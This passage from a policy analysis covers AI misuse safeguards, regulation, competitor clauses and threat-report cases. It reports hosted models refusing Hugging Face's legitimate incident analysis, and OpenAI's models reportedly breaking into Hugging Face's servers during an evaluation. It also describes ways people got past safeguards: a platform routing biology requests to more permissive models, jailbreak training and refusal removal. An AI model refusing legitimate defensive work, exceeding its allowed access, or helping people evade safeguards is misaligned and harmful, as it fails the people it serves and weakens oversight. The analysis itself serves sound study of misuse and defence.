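Classifiers also use computation on every request, and each company has to pay to build and test them no matter how few customers it has. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, several people at China's main AI conference argued that American limits on chip sales leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for safety testing. They also want the limits lifted, which gives them an obvious reason to make this argument. The limits could plausibly reduce testing, which takes a lot of computation, but they poorly explain why a developer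 hasn't published a framework.

Capabilities spread more easily than safeguards because customers pay for capabilities. A developer can improve its product by copying a better training method, but copying a classifier mostly protects people who aren't its customers. Open-weight developers also have fewer lasting safeguards to copy, and the main one, filtering the training data as Moonshot did, can make the product worse.

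### Whom the laws bind

Laws can spread safeguards to companies that wouldn't choose them. The European Union, California and China all have relevant rules in force, but the rules differ in which developers they cover and what they require.

| Rules | Developers covered | Main demands concerning misuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Those offering the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
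| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above 500 million dollars | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Those offering services to the public in China | Mostly control of content | In force since 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | None | Voluntary guidance | Third version in September 2026 |

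The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can add other models with similar capabilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which lists CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

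Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model from these duties. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for free and open-source models covers only some transparency requirements, and only for models without systemic risk. The developer of a large open-weight model must therefore reduce the same risks as the developer of a hosted model, but has fewer lasting safeguards available.

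The Code could also help good methods spread. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet or exceed best practice. If one company develops a better safeguard, the others may have to match it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

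Mistral's signature shows that a company can do safety work without publishing documents about it. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that companies give much of this information to regulators under EU law, whereas California makes them publish it. Mistral could therefore have a private framework that neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute has seen. If so, other developers can't read about its methods and copy them.

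SB 53 turns voluntary frameworks into legal duties for California's largest developers. They must say how they identify dangerous capabilities, how they will respond to them and how they use outside evaluators, and they must review the framework every year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). They must also follow their frameworks, but the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company with a weak framework can comply by doing little. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls its approach "very light-touch".

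California's AI bill sets fines of up to a million dollars per violation, according to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The damage to its reputation from breaking a published promise may matter more.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk treats CBRN weapons and cyberattacks differently. It covers expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. It also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore exclude attacks in which a person directs the model step by step, a common form of misuse. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach to California's, is due to take effect in January 2027.

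China regulates AI services more actively than the United States does, but the Asia Society reports that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. It also reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules. Such developers have little reason to prevent catastrophic misuse unless the rules require it, but they might adopt safeguards quickly if the government did require them.

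China's government has mostly used guidance to spread safeguards. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the framework's first version as helpful but non-binding. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks could become a basis for later policy. A third version followed in September 2026, the same month that Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI. The Jamestown Foundation, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, says China may introduce different levels of control for open-weight models.

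Official tests in China also put little public pressure on individual developers. In July 2025, a government research institute rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI as medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute kept most results anonymous, so customers couldn't tell which developer to avoid.

### Developers and copies out of reach

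Thresholds based on training computation miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both fall below $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold above which EU law automatically counts a model as having systemic risk. GPT-4 exceeds that threshold, although Kimi K2.5 is far more capable. Newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are larger and may exceed it too. As training methods improve, the thresholds will probably miss increasingly capable models unless regulators lower them or add such models individually.

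California's threshold is ten times higher. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that the law's most significant duties also depend on the developer's revenue in the previous year. This exemption protects small firms from paperwork, but it means a new company could release a very capable model before it earns enough to need a safety framework. Attackers could misuse such a model regardless of the developer's revenue.

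China's rules don't close this gap. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. A model can therefore be trained with too little computation for the main EU and Californian duties to apply, satisfy China's content rules and still help someone attack a computer network.

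Altered copies are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who does it may also be anonymous. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that neither current regulations nor safeguards can contain the risk from such copies. The Commission could order a developer to recall a published model, but the order wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

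Governments can act much faster against hosted models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. That month, people were downloading GLM-5.2 while the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The order affected a company with some of the strongest safeguards but not GLM-5.2, which had weaker safeguards and was already available for anyone to download.

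It is too early to tell how much effect the European rules will have. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the models' poor results show only what companies did when they had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Repeating the tests on the models' successors could help show whether enforcement makes a difference.

### Competitor clauses

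Company policies can also spread weaker safeguards when competitor clauses let a developer relax its protections in response to a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six companies took rivals' models into account in this way, explicitly or by implication.

| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then urge the US government to act |
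| OpenAI | Could lower its safeguards after confirming the rival's release, if overall risk didn't rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind | Regarded some safeguards as much less valuable unless the whole industry used them |
| Meta | Put a model in its highest risk class only if an attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Assessed the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
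| Amazon | Assessed the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's further conditions were that it would announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that it had done so. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them, but removed that sentence in September. xAI's policy had no such clause. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that had used such a clause.

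The clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the amount of risk that one model adds to the total. If a rival publishes the weights of a model as capable as OpenAI's but without safeguards, an attacker who can't get past OpenAI's classifiers can use that model instead, so the classifiers no longer prevent the attack. They still cost money and block some requests from legitimate biologists. Removing them would therefore help OpenAI's customers without giving the attacker any new capability.

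This argument is reasonable for a narrow class of tasks. If any student can download a model that explains a particular software flaw, a hosted model probably achieves little by refusing to explain it. The argument is weaker for a company at the frontier, because no unguarded model can yet match its best model. Kimi K3's release could justify relaxing safeguards on tasks that Kimi K3 does equally well, but not on advanced exploits that only the leading American models could produce.

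Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, a capability would count as less serious once a second company had it, even though attackers would then have more ways to get it. If two equally capable models could each help with the same attack, the attack wouldn't depend on either one, so neither would belong in the highest risk class. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

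### Why the argument can fail

To use a competitor clause safely, a company has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well it is protected. Judging this is difficult even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. A company knows much less about a rival's model, because the rival may exaggerate the model's abilities or keep some safeguards secret.

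The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is to wrongly judge at least one rival's safeguards inadequate, which is enough to make it believe that it can lower its own. Suppose a company has nine rivals, all with adequate safeguards, and a 5 per cent chance of misjudging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.95^9$, or about 37 per cent.

Public tests reduce this uncertainty but could make the clauses easier to invoke. FAR.AI's leaderboard embarrasses companies with weak safeguards, which gives them a reason to improve, but it also gives their competitors credible evidence of the weakness. Which effect matters more depends on whether customers and governments respond to the results.

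Even if a company judges its rival correctly, total risk may not stay the same, because some attackers stick to a familiar model and others combine several. Accidental harm also grows with the number of users. For example, a second company that drops its protections against a chatbot encouraging self-harm puts its own users at risk, whatever the first company has done.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safeguards might then decline across the industry. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their protections at once, or each company could make small reductions that look harmless on their own. Ten successive decisions that each raise total risk by 3 per cent would together raise it by 34 per cent ($1.03^{10}\approx1.34$). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this decline only if the rival has some safeguards, since almost any safeguard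 is stronger than none.

The same reasoning would sound odd in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut back on maintenance because another airline had more crashes. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can switch to another model, whereas an airline's maintenance protects its passengers whatever other airlines do. It still holds for accidents and for attackers who don't switch.

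The law may also restrict the clauses. The EU's Code of Practice seems to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether it may do so for misuse safeguards. If a company recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the protection, it would struggle to argue in a lawsuit that the harm was unforeseeable.

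### Anthropic's 2026 policy

In the most prominent retreat so far, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument, because one company's pause may achieve little if less careful companies carry on.

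The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pledge. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own promises to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. This supports the worry that companies relax their commitments together, although they may have been responding to the same commercial pressure rather than to one another.

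At least at first, Anthropic's weaker pledge did not lead to weaker safeguards on its released models. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 five months after the change and found no universal jailbreaks. A company can keep investing in classifiers while refusing to pause development. But pausing was the fallback for a model that no available safeguard could make safe, and a test of current models can't show what Anthropic would do in that situation.

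METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of Anthropic's policy since February, up to version 3.4. Anyone who relies on a company's promises therefore has to keep checking whether they have changed. California's law makes this easier by requiring large developers to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from making the change.

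## Which models people have used for attack and defence

Competitor clauses make sense only if people who can't misuse one model misuse another instead. Timm and colleagues write that terrorists "could potentially shop around" for a model that will help them, but tests of safeguards can't show how often this happens. The main evidence comes from threat reports in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe people they caught misusing their models. Some of those people moved to a less protected model after a refusal, while others kept using a well-protected one, apparently because of its abilities, its price or habit.

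### Attackers who stayed with a guarded model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. The group could have run an open-weight model instead, and then no company could have monitored its use or banned its account. But the open-weight models released earlier that year were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tasks, and an attack that runs without supervision needs a model that rarely gets stuck.

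Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that by then every kind of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same way of working.

| User | Models | Apparent reason for the choice | How Anthropic found the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Claude | Ability to automate most of the operation | Not disclosed |
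| French-speaking political activist | Claude, with other models in a supporting role | Free access through stolen accounts | Not disclosed |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Several copies of Claude at once | Programming skill | Internal investigation |
| Platform for virus researchers | Claude, then a competitor's model | Fewer refusals | A classifier blocked a request |
| Bird flu researcher | Two of the weaker Claude models | Classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones | Not disclosed |
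| Builder of a surveillance system in Mali | Claude to build it, a local model to run it | Programming skill, then independence | Not disclosed |
| Political campaigner in Kenya | Claude, and apparently ChatGPT | Unclear | Tip from OpenAI |
| Z.AI | Claude Fable, then Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model | Weaker safeguards | Not disclosed |

*Selected cases from Anthropic. Most of the reasons are inferences from what the users did.*

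Several attackers used whatever model they could get at someone else's expense. An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's model and charges the use to the key's owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key they had stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the activity look like the key owner's. The thief's choice of model depends partly on which company the victim pays, so a popular model will appear in many such attacks whatever its safeguards.

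A Russian-speaking criminal operation stole keys to several companies' models from an AI firm, then attacked about thirty AI firms in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but it failed. It probably wanted the model for its capability, though an unreleased model might also have had weaker safeguards.

After a refusal, people often changed their request and kept using the model. The group in Yemen, which was developing guided rockets and missiles, kept using Claude for guidance software even though Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests. A company selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording when Claude refused. In Iran, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from a developer of spying software, who then had more success with requests that looked harmless.

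Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. Boko Haram may train its members to defeat safeguards because models without safeguards are less useful to them, or because they don't know which other models would help. Williams and colleagues raise the second possibility about attackers in general.

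### Users who moved after a refusal

The clearest evidence of switching comes from five biology cases in Anthropic's report. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. Terrorists might respond to being blocked differently from these scientists.

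In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a model from one of Anthropic's competitors.

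Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if the platform still sent Claude a request that Claude would normally reject.

This kind of switching takes no effort from the person who wants the answer. The calculations in "The arithmetic of adding developers" assume that attackers have to find and try other models themselves, and that some give up or never start. An intermediary can do that search once for all its customers. If such platforms become common, people could get answers from a poorly guarded model they have never heard of.

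The bird flu researcher planned experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so all these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had less strict safeguards. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher continued with Haiku 4.5. The researcher may have stayed with Claude out of habit, since other companies offered more capable models, but may also have tried those without Anthropic knowing.

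Users in the other three cases had little reason to switch. One used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. They also allowed most of the work in the other two cases, which involved venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts from designing new compounds. In both cases where the classifiers seriously obstructed the work, it ended up on a less protected model, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

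Another case of switching involves distillation. According to Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, Z.AI tried to collect Claude Fable's answers on cybersecurity before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Z.AI gave up. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic gives no further evidence of this motive. A company that builds language models can also compare safeguards much better than most attackers can.

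Z.AI and the bird flu researcher both found a less protected model at Anthropic itself, so people could still have one to switch to even if there were only one developer.

Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models worth including in the report. That fits the idea that strong safeguards push people to other models, but fewer people had the chance to misuse these two, because Fable had been public only since June 2026 and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

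### Several models for different jobs

People who use more than one model aren't necessarily avoiding safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that more of the people it banned seemed to be using several models. One propaganda operation, probably from Russia, asked ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution* adds that many of the operations in that report used ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude. OpenAI's February 2026 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, also described people using several models, with different ones at different stages of an operation.

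Many of these users divided work among models according to what each did well or cheaply. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to play invented people in conversation, a small model from another company to suggest short replies, and a third model to make pictures. A fake-news producer in Bangladesh had Claude write image descriptions, presumably for another model to use, because Claude couldn't generate images. Neither case resembles the pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, which combined a capable model with a compliant one.

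People have used private models in a few cases, and again refusals by hosted models may not be the reason. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system uses a language model on local computers to write reports on people. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but did not affect the system. A Chinese military researcher connected a private model to targeting software that Claude had helped to write. Intelligence services have obvious reasons to keep such data on their own machines, even if every hosted model would do what they asked.

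Sellers' descriptions of criminal AI services are unreliable evidence of which models the services use. The operators of Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground markets, advertise it as a private, self-hosted AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. But Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. The operators had an incentive to lie, since customers would prefer a service that no AI company can monitor or shut off. By contrast, the extremist chatbot that Tech Against Terrorism found was built on a model without safeguards.

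Sellers can also use false labels to hide a weaker product. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Claude accounts. The scheme depended on demand for discounted Claude access, although many of the customers were probably ordinary programmers.

### Why published cases can't give the shares

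Nearly every case in Anthropic's report involves Claude because Anthropic investigates misuse of Claude. A developer that never looks for misuse has no cases to publish, so the report's cases are not evidence that attackers prefer Claude or avoid companies that publish no such reports.

Companies that host their models can see much of what users do with them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of a propaganda operation who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. No company sees such requests when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

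Suppose that a fraction $h$ of all misuse takes place on hosted models, that a fraction $d_h$ of those cases ends up in a published report, and that a fraction $d_o$ of the cases on private copies does. The share of published cases that involve hosted models is then

$$\frac{h\,d_h}{h\,d_h+(1-h)\,d_o}$$

Published cases of misuse could mostly involve hosted models whether attackers mostly use hosted models or private copies. Nobody knows what share of each kind of misuse comes to light, so the rates here are invented. If 20 per cent of hosted cases and 1 per cent of private ones came to light, and misuse were split evenly, 95 per cent of published cases would involve hosted models. If only a tenth of misuse took place on hosted models, they would still account for 69 per cent of published cases.

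Victims usually can't tell from an attack which model directed it. When the AI company Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, it said it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in during an evaluation (Willison, 2026). If the intruder had used a private copy of an open-weight model, no company would have had records that could identify the model.

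Switching to another company's model is even harder to observe than misuse. When someone stops using their account, the company cannot tell whether they gave up, opened a new one or found a more helpful model. Anthropic learned a lot about the virus researchers' platform partly because its developer used Claude to write much of the code that sent requests elsewhere. A company has no such record when someone just opens another company's website.

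Companies also describe only some of the misuse they find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its September report describes only a few operations, chosen because they were notable and new. Attackers who are good at hiding are also missing. Some of the people Anthropic caught had reached Claude through services that don't keep the contents of conversations.

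Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a somewhat wider range of evidence, combining evidence from Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm, which helps organisations after an attack. These investigations can find AI-written tools whichever company made the model, but they miss attacks that nobody notices or calls Mandiant about.

### How much harm the models added

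Anthropic calls the extra harm that an attacker can do with AI "uplift", and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The cyber cases suggest a large effect on speed and scale. AI agents did nearly all the work when one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic says that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people.

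That judgement is plausible, but it was made without a comparison group. A person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins in the report, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. AI mostly made familiar attacks easier, but there are signs that it is doing more than that. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google had for the first time found criminals attacking a previously unknown software flaw with an exploit it believes they developed using AI.

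People who use a model to produce more don't always do more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. The propaganda that reached the most people was published by Russian state media, which already had an audience. In Yemen, the weapons developers fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had gone wrong.

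All these comparisons are with a world without AI. To judge what one more poorly guarded model adds, we would need to know what the same people could have done with the next best model available to them. The bird flu case comes closest to this comparison. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that its stronger models would have helped substantially more. If so, the safeguards reduced the harm even though they didn't stop the work. But this is Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards, and the result would have been different if an equally capable rival model had answered everything.

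The best controlled evidence on biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some use mid-2025 language models, while the others had the internet but no language model. Of the 77 people with a model, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the whole series, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed an important effect. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to about 7 points better. The models could therefore have doubled the novices' chance of success without the trial detecting it. The result is evidence against a very large effect, such as half the novices succeeding. It also suggests that practical laboratory skill was a serious obstacle that written advice didn't remove.

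We can't tell from the trial how much a 2026 model would help the same people, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't say the same of its current models. The trial is also weak evidence about Anthropic's five cases, because it tested novices and the users in those cases were scientists, some with access to high-containment laboratories. An expert who already has the practical skills may gain far more than a novice from a model that can design an experiment.

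### When safeguards stopped the defenders

During the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, the company's security team had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Because the attackers were fast, the team needed to work out quickly which passwords and data they had reached and which actions were decoys. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models did in hours what would take a skilled person weeks.

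The team first sent the records to leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests contained real attack commands, and the companies' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

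Claude Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's tests partly because of the same strict blocking that hindered the team. The team found GLM-5.2 useful because it rarely refuses technical work, which had worried its evaluators.

This is one incident, and Hugging Face is an unusual victim. It has the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice, and its business depends on open-weight models. A hospital or a small company might have had no alternative once the hosted models refused. Published cases of defence are also biased towards refusals, because a refusal during an attack is more newsworthy than a hosted model helping a security team. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

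Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the same advice and also recommends testing any hosted model on real attack material in advance. Companies that host models could reduce the problem by approving security teams beforehand for a less restricted version, which would give defenders a stronger model than GLM-5.2. But running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also let Hugging Face keep the attack records, and the passwords in them, off another company's servers.

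## The policy dispute over limits, minimum standards and preparation

The open-weight model that helped Hugging Face investigate an attack could also help someone carry one out, so governments disagree about what to do with such models. Some proposals would limit who can build or release the most capable models. Others would strengthen safeguards at the developers where they are weakest, and still others would prepare for dangerous capabilities on the assumption that they will spread. These proposals affect different quantities: the number of developers, each one's chance of having inadequate safeguards, the delay before a poorly guarded model appears, and the harm people can do with it.

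### Limiting who can build

The best argument for limits is that a government can enforce them before a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which are easier to track than software. A government can't undo the release of a model's weights after a company has published them.

Limits on who can build frontier models mainly reduce the number of developers. If ten independent developers each have a 10 per cent chance of inadequate safeguards, halving their number cuts the chance that at least one model has inadequate safeguards from 65 per cent to 41 per cent. Halving each developer's chance instead cuts it by almost the same amount, to 40 per cent.

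But the effect of a limit depends on which developers it removes. Suppose nine of ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of inadequate safeguards and the tenth has a 90 per cent chance. Removing five of the careful ones lowers the chance that at least one developer has inadequate safeguards only from 91 per cent to 90, while removing the careless one lowers it to 9. A limit based on wealth or size could easily keep the developer most likely to have inadequate safeguards.

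Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, has proposed unusually strict licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, under which AI companies would need a federal charter and have to renew it every ten years. Companies worth a billion dollars or more would also need approval from Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and its inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

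An American charter can't stop a company in Beijing from training a model, but chip controls might slow it down. Suppose controls leave a developer with $1/k$ of the computation it needs to match a leading model, and better methods cut the computation required by a factor of $g$ each year. The developer then catches up after

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\text{ years}$$

A developer with a third of the necessary computation would take between 8 and 22 months to catch up, using Epoch AI's range of 1.8 to 5.3 for $g$. Chip controls therefore mostly lengthen the lag, though they also reduce the number of developers if some give up. Open-weight models have recently trailed by only three to eight months, so either the shortage has been less severe than this or developers have found ways around it.

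One way around the restrictions on chips is to rent them in another country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. A week later, the department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and on six other companies in Southeast Asia.

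American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November, members of Congress from both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

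Restrictions on distillation would also lengthen the lag by removing a source of training data. They are hard to enforce because a government would need evidence of what a foreign company trained its models on. Semafor reports that some AI experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable.

### Concentration of power

Limits can also leave a few companies in control of a technology that many people depend on. Bernardi and colleagues list more widely shared decision-making power and less market concentration among the benefits of publishing weights. A small group of licensed developers could charge more, decide which research to allow and lobby against new competitors.

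The government that grants the licences gains power too. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions. A licensing authority could make such decisions routinely, and not always for security reasons. If Congress had to approve each large company, political connections could affect approval as much as safeguards do.

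Supporters of licensing can reply that a few companies already dominate and that a licence can include conditions that limit their power. Under Jayapal's proposal, a company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. A government could also license every developer that passes a published test. That would answer much of the objection, but the licence would then work mainly as a minimum standard and might not reduce the number of developers.

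### Restricting the release of weights

A government can also let a company build a model but restrict the release of its weights. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a tiered system in which developers may release more as they show that doing so is safe. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would have to provide evidence that their models stay within the thresholds. This would lower the chance that an open-weight developer publishes a dangerous model and lengthen the lag for models that have to wait.

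The main weakness is that a developer elsewhere can publish what another withholds. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from May 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high CBRN risk. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model the same month, and R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability rather than help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common rule required anyone to check.

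The White House also considered banning Chinese open-weight models, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed an open letter defending open weights, which thezvi interprets as a response to the possible ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was promoting open models at the same time, and thezvi attributes this to Nvidia's commercial interests.

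Defenders of open weights make both security and economic arguments. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot says open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Bernardi and colleagues argue that publishing a model encourages innovation and lets outsiders examine it.

thezvi considers frontier open-weight models unsafe and thinks nothing can fix this. He argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. This seems right, because if some model would be catastrophic to publish, an effective law has to be able to stop its publication. But it doesn't tell us whether any current model is that dangerous. A column in Semafor judged in July that China's open models didn't yet appear capable of much damage, though they could become so.

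The same column calls enforcing a ban "futile". That is too strong, because a ban could stop American companies from hosting the models, and few attackers have the hardware to run the largest ones themselves. But a well-equipped attacker could download the weights from another country, while a company like Hugging Face would obey the law and lose a tool it had used in an emergency. So a ban would probably hinder defenders more reliably than it would hinder the most dangerous attackers.

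### Raising the floor

Minimum standards lower each developer's chance of having inadequate safeguards without changing the number of developers. FAR.AI's tests suggest that safeguards could improve considerably, since its Minimal Standard requires only defences that several developers already use. A common rule also removes one of the pressures in the race models, because a company that blocks dangerous cyber requests no longer risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

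The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and their duties would increase with their size.

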